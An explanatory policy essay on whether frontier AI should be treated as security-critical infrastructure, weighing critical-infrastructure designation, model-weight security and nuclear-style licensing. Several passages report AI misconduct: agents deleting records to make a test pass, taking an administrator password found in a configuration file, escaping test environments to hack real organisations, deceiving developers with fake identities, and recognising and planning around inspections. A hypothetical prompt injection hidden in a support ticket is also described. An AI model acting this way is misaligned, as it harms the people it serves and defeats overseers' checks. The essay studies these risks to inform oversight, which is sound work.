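# Should AI Be Treated as Security-Critical Infrastructure? Commercial Pressure, Safety-First Development and Incentives

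## What it means to call an AI system security-critical

A security-critical system is one whose compromise or misbehaviour could cause serious harm, so the people who build and run it put security requirements ahead of features and schedule. Examples include power grids, nuclear reactors and aircraft controls. People disagree about whether AI belongs in this category, and the debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Those who want to treat AI as security-critical fear that companies racing to ship features and cut costs will neglect safety. Others answer that speed also has benefits, or that safeguards belong where people use AI.

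The comparison with reactors sounded odder when AI mostly answered questions, because a person still decided what to do with a chatbot's wrong answer. An agent is an AI model that takes actions with software tools, such as running commands and editing files, often for hours and with little supervision.

Suppose a hospital gives a coding agent access to its records system so that it can repair old software, such as a form that fails to save or a laboratory link that drops test results. The agent reads the source code, writes and tests changes and, if the hospital allows it, installs them in the live system. The login it needs for this work also gives it access to patients' allergies, drug doses and home addresses. Although the hospital bought it as a programming tool, an error by the agent in the patient data could lead a nurse to give the wrong dose.

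### Features and safety

A feature is something a customer can see and will pay for. For the hospital, it might be an agent that installs its own repairs overnight without anyone's approval. Safety work on the same product would mean testing whether the agent ever opens records it has no reason to open, and building a way to undo what it did. Customers notice the overnight repairs at once, but they don't notice that there is no way to undo them until something has gone wrong. The feature and the safety work need the same engineers in the same weeks, so somebody has to decide which comes first.

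In May 2024, Jan Leike made the best-known complaint that a leading company had decided wrongly. He had co-led the Superalignment team at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which studied how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that he left because "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He also said that OpenAI "must become a safety-first AGI company", as quoted in The Independent's *Ex-Open AI leader rips company for putting ‘shiny new things’ ahead*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine about as broadly capable as a person. Earlier that week, OpenAI had demonstrated a model update that could mimic the cadences of human speech.

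This was one manager's account, given after a long quarrel with the company's leadership. Ilya Sutskever, who had led the team with Leike and left the same week, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. What happened to the team gives Leike's account some support. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, and the newsletter Obsolete, citing Fortune, wrote that it never got the computing power OpenAI had promised. Leike's statement describes OpenAI in 2024 and does not prove anything about companies today, though critics have since pointed to rushed releases at OpenAI and Google. It is still the plainest short description of the order of priorities that a security-critical label would reverse.

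### Safety and security

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whatever the cause, while security is protection against deliberate attack or unauthorised action. A system can have one without the other. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) describe a medical AI that keeps out every intruder but is unsafe because of its biases, and a self-driving car that behaves well in normal conditions but can be hacked remotely.

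They explain the difference between protecting against accidents and protecting against attacks with an example in which Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob computes it again, and if noise has garbled the text, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. This catches accidental errors but not deliberate changes by Eve, who can compute a new checksum for her altered message. To detect her changes, Alice and Bob have to compute the number with a secret key that she lacks.

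A hospital's tests of its agent have the same gap. A thousand ordinary repair jobs will show roughly how often the agent makes mistakes, but very little about what it does when someone plants a trap in the next job, because an attacker looks for a case the tests left out.

Writers on AI draw the line between safety and security differently. Lin and colleagues distinguish them by intent, treating unintended harm as a safety problem and deliberate attack as a security problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "safety" more broadly to mean that a system is unlikely to cause harm through either misuse or malfunction, and keeps "security" for resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks. The broader sense suits the comparison with infrastructure better, because the wrong dose harms a patient whether a bug or an attacker caused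 it. Each kind of failure can also lead to the other. Lin and colleagues point out that a hijacked car can crash, and that a model that relies on its inputs too readily gives an attacker a way in.

### Three sources of harm

Some harm begins with an attack on the AI system itself. A thief can copy the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and then run the model without the developer's safeguards. A saboteur can poison the training data so that the model learns, for example, to write a hidden weakness into certain kinds of programs. An attacker can also hide instructions in something the model will read, which is called prompt injection. At the hospital, this could be a sentence in a support ticket with an instruction to copy the patient table to an outside address. A human technician would find the instruction strange, but the agent may carry it out. *The Invisible Backbone*,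 a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also counts distillation as an attack, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one.

Other attackers use AI as a tool, so even an organization that uses no AI can be a victim. *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn* (Starks, August 2026) reported that hackers were aiming AI-generated scripts at Siemens programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial equipment. Water, food and energy were among the sectors at risk. ARI describes hospitals and utilities hurrying to patch flaws while attackers use AI to exploit them.

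The remaining source is the model's own conduct. The model may malfunction, or it may show misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what its developers or users intend. If the hospital tells the agent to make a failing test pass, the agent might delete the patient records that make it fail. If its login lacks the permissions a job needs, it might use an administrator's password that it finds in a configuration file. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had all said that their models escaped from test environments that summer and hacked real organisations.

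This kind of conduct is hard to classify by intent. Using the borrowed password counts as a safety failure because no person meant any harm. But the hospital's security staff see an intruder in the database with a stolen credential, and they need much the same monitoring and access controls as they would against a criminal. That is a good reason for "security" to cover unauthorised action as well as attack.

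A single event can also have more than one source. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical electricity grid whose operator uses an AI assistant to diagnose faults. The assistant consults manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices, and an adversary tampers with one of these. The assistant then recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. A human operator must approve the action, and does so because they are short of time, tired of alarms and the advice looks like normal procedure. Other tools reuse the bad information, and the strain spreads to neighbouring systems. The scenario illustrates why human approval alone may not be a sufficient safeguard.

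### What US law counts as critical

Calling a system "security-critical" is an engineer's judgement about a particular use of it, whereas "critical infrastructure" is a legal term that, in the United States, dates from the months after the September 2001 attacks. In *Critical infrastructures protection* (42 U.S.C. 5195c), the U.S. Congress defined it as physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or any combination of these. The same section makes it national policy that disruptions be rare, brief, limited in area and manageable.

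The federal government lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including healthcare but not AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, in *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates federal work on these sectors, and each has a lead agency. Private firms own much of the infrastructure, and the government deals with them largely through voluntary partnerships, so being listed does not by itself subject a firm to the kind of regulation that governs nuclear reactors. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, August 2026) describes a campaign to add AI to the list, which would require meeting criteria that CISA has proposed for new sectors.

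The statutory definition is based on what would happen if a system stopped working or ceased to exist. That covers a hospital whose records system goes down, but it fits less well when an AI agent keeps working and swaps two patients' allergies without anyone noticing. Much of the worry about frontier models is about this second kind of failure, in which the system runs normally but does the wrong thing.

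Practice has moved somewhat away from this wording. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from protecting individual assets to keeping functions going, so that the failure of any one part matters less. In a hospital, protecting the asset means locking the server room, while keeping the function going means that the wards can still give the right drugs when the server is down, from paper charts if necessary. The early attempt to list assets in a national database also went badly. The database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, by which time it included petting zoos and water parks. Calling "AI" critical raises the same difficulty, because the term covers both frontier models and spam filters.

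### Three things the proposal can mean

People who want AI treated as security-critical may want to protect the AI industry as a national asset, restrict AI as a hazard, or harden the places where people use it. These policies would require quite different measures at a hospital, for example.

| Policy | The developer | The hospital | The state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the industry | Guards weights and training data against theft and tampering; shares news of attacks with rivals and government | Reports attacks on its agent; receives warnings about flaws in the underlying model | Lists AI as a sector, names a lead agency, sets security baselines |
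| Restrict the hazard | Tests the model for dangerous abilities and misalignment; convinces an outside examiner before release | Uses only approved models, and loses the agent if approval lapses | Sets the standard, checks the evidence, can refuse or withdraw permission |
| Harden the places of use | Supplies narrow permissions, full logs and a reliable way to stop the agent | Lets the agent work on a copy of the system without real patients; has a person approve each change | Writes rules for hospitals, inspects them, helps those that cannot afford the work |

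ARI argues that AI models need protection because only a handful of companies build the models that other sectors depend on. A flaw in one model can spread through all the software built on it, and no company can defend against that alone. On this view, the model is a valuable asset threatened mainly by thieves and saboteurs.

Restriction, by contrast, treats the model as the danger. It is the policy that best fits the comparison with reactors and aircraft, and it relies on two kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards before training or release continues. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A framework might require stronger safeguards for any model able to break into a well-defended network before customers get it. A safety case would have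 to give evidence that a particular agent, with a particular login, is safe enough to work on a particular hospital's records. At least 12 companies had frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The companies write these frameworks themselves to set out what they intend to do. US government guidance on testing agents recommends independent auditors, as Johnson reported, but following it is voluntary.

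Protection and restriction can conflict. Suppose thousands of hospitals depend on one model and an examiner finds that it conceals its mistakes. A regulator acting on the hazard view would withdraw approval, causing the kind of sudden, nationwide disruption that infrastructure policy exists to prevent. Someone who believes AI is critical can therefore support designation and oppose licensing, or the reverse.

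Hardening limits what a model can reach without changing the model itself. Thapa and colleagues call this "bounded deployment", which combines scoped permissions, controlled access to tools, isolation from other systems, human approval at set points, and a way to restore the previous state. It limits the damage whether the agent has been tricked, has malfunctioned or is misaligned, and an operator such as a hospital does not need to know which. The government's role can be as limited as urging companies to act. In September 2026, Starks (2026) reported in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* that Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, had urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents in critical infrastructure.

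This requires a lot of the hospital. Thapa and colleagues note that operators of critical infrastructure run old systems around the clock, have few chances to test anything, and buy AI as a black box that the vendor controls. A hospital's precautions with its own agent also don't restrain an attacker who uses the same model from outside. The hospital's protection from that attacker depends on the safeguards the developer built into the model and on how quickly the hospital can patch its own software.

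## The case for naming AI a critical infrastructure sector

ARI published the fullest argument for protecting AI as a national asset in August 2026. It wants the president to add AI to the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which he can do by memorandum without waiting for Congress. ARI argues that AI companies already have commercial reasons to keep out competitors, criminals and dishonest employees, but that this protection stops at the company's perimeter and no company can hold off a foreign state alone.

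ARI divides the sector into four parts, which it nicknames brains, brawn, building blocks and benefit delivery. The brains are the models, with their weights, training software and evaluation systems. The brawn is the data centres and machines that run the models. The building blocks are chip design, chip manufacturing and their supply chain, and benefit delivery is the platforms customers use to reach a model. For the hospital's coding agent, the sector would include the agent's developer, the data centre, the chipmaker and the cloud service that the hospital logs in to, but not the hospital.

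### CISA's four criteria

In the defence act for 2021, Congress asked CISA for a way to decide whether to add new critical infrastructure sectors. CISA proposed four criteria, and ARI argues that AI meets all of them.

A sector must be a collection of assets, systems or networks that provide common functions. ARI's four parts contribute to one product but have little else in common. They face different risks, from slightly impure materials that can ruin a chip plant's output to a stolen password that can let a thief take a model developer's main asset. Much of the world's chip manufacturing is also in East Asia, where a US designation would give no agency authority. ARI leaves the choice of firms to a later assessment by CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which would be based on how advanced a system is, where people use it and what harm it could do. That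 assessment might produce a workable list, but until then only frontier developers and their largest data centres clearly belong in the sector.

Disruption of the sector must also have debilitating effects on security, the economy, public health or safety. To show this, ARI relies partly on how many people use AI. In a 2024 survey by Ernst & Young, 64 percent of federal employees used it at least several times a week, but an official who loses a drafting tool for a day mostly just works more slowly. The report also cites AI's dependence on power and communications. For example, most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, and losing 0.1 percent of the data packets between machines can stall a training run. We learn much more from this about how an enemy could switch AI off than about what the country would suffer as a result.

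ARI's best example is a failed attack from July 2025, when someone slipped malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon's coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error kept the instructions from running. This reach is the strongest reason to think AI meets the criterion, because many sectors rely on the same few models. Dependence is also growing. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) said in December that AI was becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than safeguards could keep up. The evidence of risk is stronger for a corrupted model that keeps running in thousands of places than for a simple outage.

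The third criterion is that existing rules and institutions fail to manage the sector's risks. When the White House renewed the list in 2024, it left out two earlier candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unusual enough. ARI answers that no authority governs AI's risks at the scale its use demands, and that poisoned training data and stolen weights have no parallel elsewhere. The point about unusual threats is convincing, but the officials' reason for rejecting space applies to AI at least as well. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, told Johnson that she wanted CISA in charge because AI would be "so prevalent across different infrastructure".

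Binding rules are still incomplete. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from the American Security Project, a national security think tank, notes that no general federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres. Data centres also rarely report physical break-ins, because they are not required to.

The last criterion is that the sector would benefit from the coordination a designation brings. In April 2026 the White House science office described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. A developer can block thousands of accounts that ask suspiciously systematic questions, but the people behind them can move to a rival's model. The rival may not know what to look for, so it would help if developers shared this information.

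The government has started coordinating without a designation, which complicates ARI's argument. S&P Global reported that on 14 July the administration announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information on cyber threats and how to fix them. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) described a plan for AI developers and providers of essential services to share the software flaws that advanced models find. The government also plans an information-sharing centre for AI security, though it has no timeline. According to Cybersecurity Dive, this would be the first such centre for a technology instead of a sector.

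### What designation would and would not do

Designating AI as critical infrastructure would give it a lead agency to assess risks, develop security standards with industry and identify the firms whose failure would do the most damage. Intelligence agencies would study threats to the sector and share what they could. Johnson reports that designated sectors can also get incident response, help keeping operations running, security software and real-time threat intelligence, often for free.

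In return, ARI wants companies to be covered by the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires covered organisations to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours. The act depends on a detailed regulation, which CISA was still finalising in September 2026, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

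ARI's proposal would not require developers to test a model before release or to delay one. It lists "evaluation and alignment systems" among the sector's assets, but as property to protect, alongside the weights. The enforceable standards it asks for would cover the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI infrastructure, and Congress would have to start the process. Federal testing before release is a separate, voluntary arrangement under an executive order of June 2026, which Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026) summarise in *AI*. A developer in a listed sector could therefore release an untested model without breaking any rule that came with the listing. It probably also wouldn't have to report an error such as its agent swapping two patients' allergies, if no security breach had occurred.

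Mittelsteadt (2024), in *Critical Risks*, points out that officials built the current critical infrastructure system after 2001 to share information about threats, and warns against basing AI regulation on it. Designation could even speed up AI development, since the benefits ARI lists include financing, emergency production powers and faster construction permits. That would be a drawback for anyone whose main worry is companies racing each other.

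### The narrower case for data centres

The American Security Project wants only AI data centres to be listed as a 17th critical infrastructure sector under CISA. Data centres fit the legal definition more easily than models do, because a data centre has a physical location and people can tell when it stops working.

The think tank's main concern is "continuity of compute", which means keeping the machines running through attacks and accidents. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres able to run AI. Many large data centres get their cooling water from small local utilities with few IT staff and outdated control systems, so an attacker could also disrupt one by attacking its water utility. An attacker who controlled a data centre's workload could make its power demand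 jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts, enough to endanger the surrounding grid. Separate agencies oversee water, energy and communications, and none is responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data centre.

The proposal would deal with that. But it does little about corrupted models, the threat that best supports ARI's case, because protecting a data centre doesn't stop it from running a poisoned model. The proposal is also partly a plan for growth. The American Security Project calls for at least $500 billion of additional investment in AI computing by 2030, compared with $2 billion for cyber and physical defences.

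In September 2024, the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, including those that store ordinary health and financial records. Operators got a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre and coordinated help in an emergency. Ministers needed separate legislation to impose security duties on operators, and introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. The British experience supports the narrow reading of designation, in which it brings government help first and obligations only if lawmakers add them.

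### Protecting model weights

Model weights are harder to guard than buildings. They are files, and a developer cannot simply lock them away because the machines that answer customers need a copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights, from using stolen passwords to bribing employees. It also sets out five security levels, each defined by the type of attacker a developer could probably keep out.

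| Security level | Attacker the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional hacker making a moderate effort or looking for any easy target |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider |
| 4 | A leading state's cyber agency on a routine operation |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on an operation it treats as a top priority |

A Level 5 attacker might have a thousand experts, a billion dollars and several years. Against weaker attackers, a developer can start by keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. The developer can also limit how fast data leaves the machines. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days of uninterrupted copying to take one terabyte of weights, which gives security staff time to notice. Stopping a Level 5 attacker would require much more, including isolated networks, specially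 designed hardware and help from national security agencies. None of these measures prevents distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

In August 2025, Nevo called for a sprint to Level 5 in an essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The case for starting early is that much of the necessary technology does not exist yet, so a developer cannot buy it quickly after discovering that its newest model is valuable enough to attract a major intelligence operation. In a related proposal, ARI wants Congress to fund grants through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to create a market for security technology that can withstand attacks by states.

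Companies seem to be well short of that. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it limited the flow of data out of the systems holding its model weights and aimed to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers. Its standard did not cover the most sophisticated attackers. In August 2026 ARI still judged that private companies lacked the resources to secure their technology against states, which would put all of them below Level 5. Companies publish too little about their defences for outsiders to rate each one more precisely.

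People who see AI mainly as a hazard have more reason to support weight security than any other part of ARI's case, because a stolen model loses its safeguards. But designation alone would not fund weight security.

### Who would run the sector

Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that he expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, though perhaps as part of the existing information technology sector. A programme called ANCHOR-CI, which began in July 2026, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors and call meetings about new threats at short notice. OpenAI could get threat briefings that way without a 17th sector, but no agency would be clearly responsible for poisoned training data or stolen weights.

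Choosing that agency could be slow. Hayden predicted a turf war, as happened with space, where every part of government had to agree on who was in charge. The Commerce and Treasury departments have taken prominent roles in AI policy, and the Brennan Center notes that the June order makes CISA, the Treasury and the National Security Agency jointly responsible for setting up a classified testing process. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was missing from the public discussions when the White House promoted its new task force in the autumn. Experts told him that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

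CISA may not have the capacity to lead anyway. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and that the president's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more positions. Montgomery (2026) told a House subcommittee in April that the administration had also shut down mechanisms for working with industry. By September the agency was close to filling hundreds of vacancies, so the decline may be reversing. But Alger (2026), in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*, reported that the agency was rolling back critical infrastructure support services, which are a large part of what designation is supposed to offer.

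The government had to coordinate in this way in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious flaws in nearly every operating system during testing. Water and gas companies needed help to benefit from it. According to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*, CISA would normally have taken a leading role, but it had lost money and staff, and the administration was in litigation with Anthropic after declaring the company a supply chain risk. Water and energy were already designated as critical infrastructure sectors with lead agencies, but that did not replace CISA's lost staff or resolve the dispute with Anthropic.

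### Assets instead of sectors

Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, objects on more basic grounds, because he wants the agency to concentrate on "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most harm, instead of whole industries. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he said that the communications networks and data centres behind AI are "probably critical", but described AI itself as something "generated and derived from" critical infrastructure. CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up* reports that he also thinks the agency with the best relationship with an operator should lead, whatever the official designation.

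The breadth of the current list supports him. Mittelsteadt found that it includes perfume, bookbinding, casinos and rideshare services, and that three of the sectors account for more than half of the US economy by CISA's own figures. Such a broad list is little help in deciding what to protect first. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official who co-wrote *Load-Bearing*, expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to receive a designation eventually. But he warned Johnson against adding AI and telling it to work like the other 16 sectors, which he called "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning".

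Andersen's approach would miss a compromised model if it covered only buildings and cables. His method could still cover that case, since it doesn't require an asset to be physical. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) reported on 17 November that CISA had picked about 100 companies for talks on hardening their systems. The agency started with companies that provide the functions most important to the economy, public safety and defence, then compared them with five to six years of intelligence on what adversaries valued. A frontier developer could plausibly meet both criteria. The talks also include the suppliers each company depends on, so a port operator's energy and telecommunications providers would take part.

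US policy was moving in this direction in autumn 2026. AI was still not a listed sector, and the administration was relying on voluntary arrangements and talks with selected companies. Congress was unlikely to force a change soon. St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, reported in September that no vote on AI regulation was expected, while the House prepared to vote on shielding residents from the costs of data centres. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026) called for a report on the security of model weights.

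## The case for outside approval of dangerous models

Under designation, the company that sells a model would still decide whether it is safe enough to release. People who compare frontier models to reactors, pathogens or aircraft want someone else to have a say in that decision. Some organisations want both policies. In September 2026, ARI joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in asking Senate leaders for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits.

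Jasper Jackson (2026) argues for outside approval in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, published in the newsletter Transformer just after OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model over poor results in alignment tests. He gives OpenAI credit for the decision but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. Some of his complaints are specific to OpenAI, which had repeatedly failed to contain its own models, but his main point applies to any developer. As soon as they heard about the delay, some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and companies further behind have even more to gain from a quick release. Under that pressure, the public depends on the goodwill of people who lose money each time they are careful.

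This supports a narrower conclusion than Jackson's. It only counts against letting a company release a model without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI found the faults with its own tests, and it would keep its power to withhold a model if releases also needed outside approval.

A second veto helps only if outsiders can get enough information to use it. In a January 2026 paper, Brundage et al. wrote that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

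### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, sets out how the government could get that information. Its first step is a common hazard scale that would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish the levels of danger and the safeguards each level requires.

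The paper takes the idea from two existing systems. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could spread. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that don't make healthy adults ill, to 4, for agents such as Ebola, which staff typically handle in sealed suits with their own air supply. In both systems, a laboratory can look up the precautions before it starts work. AI companies currently choose both the danger levels and the precautions in their own safety frameworks.

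Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, much as Pentagon staff work inside weapons factories. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while a model was still in development. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented their systems could face civil liability and penalties for any resulting harm.

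The paper doesn't specify whether an examiner could stop a release. It also puts the penalties in a passage about military and intelligence AI, so they might not apply to the company that sold a hospital its coding agent.

In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted the government to have the power to stop a model's release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside companies. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

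British MPs have reached similar conclusions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in British regulation that include the lack of statutory access to models, of independent verification and of a power to stop.

### How a nuclear plant gets permission to run

A company that wants to run a reactor in the United States writes the safety case itself, in what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls a safety analysis report. In it, the company describes the plant and its site, works through possible accidents such as a broken cooling pipe, and calculates whether the reactor would stay within safe limits even if a piece of safety equipment failed at the same time.

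NRC engineers check the report, question the company, run some calculations of their own and publish their findings. A standing committee of experts reviews the case separately, and people the plant would affect can ask for a hearing. The company needs its licence before it loads fuel, well before it sells any electricity.

The licence sets operating conditions. If a backup generator breaks, for example, the operator typically has a few days to repair it before having to shut down the reactor. The operator also compares later changes to the plant with the original analysis, and asks the NRC's permission for any that could make the plant significantly less safe.

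NRC inspectors work full time at every operating plant, and the commission can order a shutdown. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The reactors stayed off for about two years.

### Which steps transfer to AI

Much of this procedure would work for AI. A developer could write a safety case, outsiders could challenge it, and inspectors could work in the developer's offices. Operating conditions may be the most useful part to copy. A licence for the hospital's coding agent could require the developer to switch the agent off if the system that monitors its actions was down for an hour. An inspector could check compliance without understanding how the model works.

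A licence to release a model may come too late. The models that broke into real organisations in the summer of 2026 did so from their developers' test environments. The closest equivalent to loading fuel is probably when a company first lets a new model act as an agent on the company's computers. The SAFE AI Act would cover that moment, since evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment.

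The risk calculation in a reactor's safety case is much harder to copy. Nuclear engineers know roughly how often pumps and generators fail because similar parts have run for decades. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and all its backup generators fail in one of every 1,000 such outages. Both should then happen together about once in 20,000 years. Engineers add up the frequencies of many such sequences to estimate the chance of core damage. The NRC's benchmark for that chance is no more than about one in 10,000 per year of operation.

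A model has no parts with known failure rates, so testers have to run the whole model many times and count the errors. If an agent completes 1,000 test jobs without a serious error, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its true rate of serious errors is below 3 in 1,000. (The rule of thumb is 3 divided by the number of clean trials.) At that rate, an agent doing a million jobs a day could make up to 3,000 serious errors a day. Testers would need about 30 million clean trials to show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in ten million.

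Even then, the result holds only if real jobs resemble the tests. Adding a second copy of the model to check the first may not help much, because both copies could miss the same error. Engineers can multiply failure rates only when the failures are independent, or when they know how often the failures occur together.

Unlike a reactor, an AI system can tell that it is being inspected. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who should control the pace of frontier AI, lists this among the places where comparisons with older fields fail, because an AI system "can read the check and plan around it". Jackson describes a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, the model created fake identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation,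 but it also attacked targets it had described as real. Testers therefore can't be sure how well its behaviour in a test predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

Reactor designs are also far more stable than AI models. The NRC's initial license for a reactor can last 40 years, whereas developers replace their best models within months. Further training, new tools or changed instructions can also alter how a model behaves. For example, OpenAI said that it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the version it had shelved. A regulator would have to decide whether each version was a repair or a new product. If every change required a full review, the regulator would never catch up, but if few changes did, customers could soon be using a model that nobody had examined.

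For now, examiners can judge a model's safeguards with more confidence than its general reliability. They can try to steal the weights, plant misbehaviour to see whether the monitors catch it, and test whether the developer can shut an agent down. A licence based on such evidence would be worth having, but it would not mean that the model was as safe as a licensed reactor, and officials should avoid implying otherwise.

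Formal approval can also fail in established fields. *Who Can Say No?* cites Boeing's 737 MAX, which regulators approved before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. The paper's other examples are Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts, and Credit Suisse, a bank that collapsed while a supervisor was working inside it. Examiners inside AI companies could fail in the same way if they came to depend on the people they were checking.

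### The voluntary system in Washington

The executive order of 2 June 2026 created a much weaker check. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies were to build classified benchmarks that measure a model's hacking ability. A model that reaches the secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release the model to "trusted partners", a group of early users that includes critical infrastructure firms.

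This amounts to a hazard scale for one kind of danger, and it doesn't list required safeguards. A high score on a hacking benchmark shows that a model could do damage, but not whether the developer's precautions are good enough. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the government is in a position to catch a mistake. The order also has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

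*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finished the detailed framework in August, weeks after agents had breached companies. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) confirmed that the text was still not public after the framework had taken effect as policy. Outsiders therefore can't compare the final rules with the order or tell what would count as a failed test. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described lawmakers' complaints about an "ad-hoc" strategy.

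| | Nuclear plant | June 2026 order | November 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The NRC, in public rules | The NSA's director, in classified benchmarks | NIST, national laboratories and other agencies, in a published scale |
| Main hazards | Accidents, sabotage and theft | Hacking ability | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Who checks | NRC staff, including inspectors at the plant | Government agencies, for up to 30 days | Federal examiners inside the company |
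| Who can stop operation | The operator or the NRC | The developer | Not specified |

The arrangement may be less voluntary than it looks. Before the framework was final, Hess (2026) listed whether it was "truly voluntary" among the open questions in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. By December, Hashim and colleagues thought the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. If they are right, companies already need the government's consent, but under rules that neither Congress nor the public has seen.

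On 29 September, the White House added an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president presented the accord as an alternative to regulation, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the six companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Outside auditors are a real addition, but the companies will choose them, as Enron chose Arthur Andersen.

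California's SB 53, the state law that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines, also relies mainly on transparency and does not require approval before release.

### Whether the government could do the job

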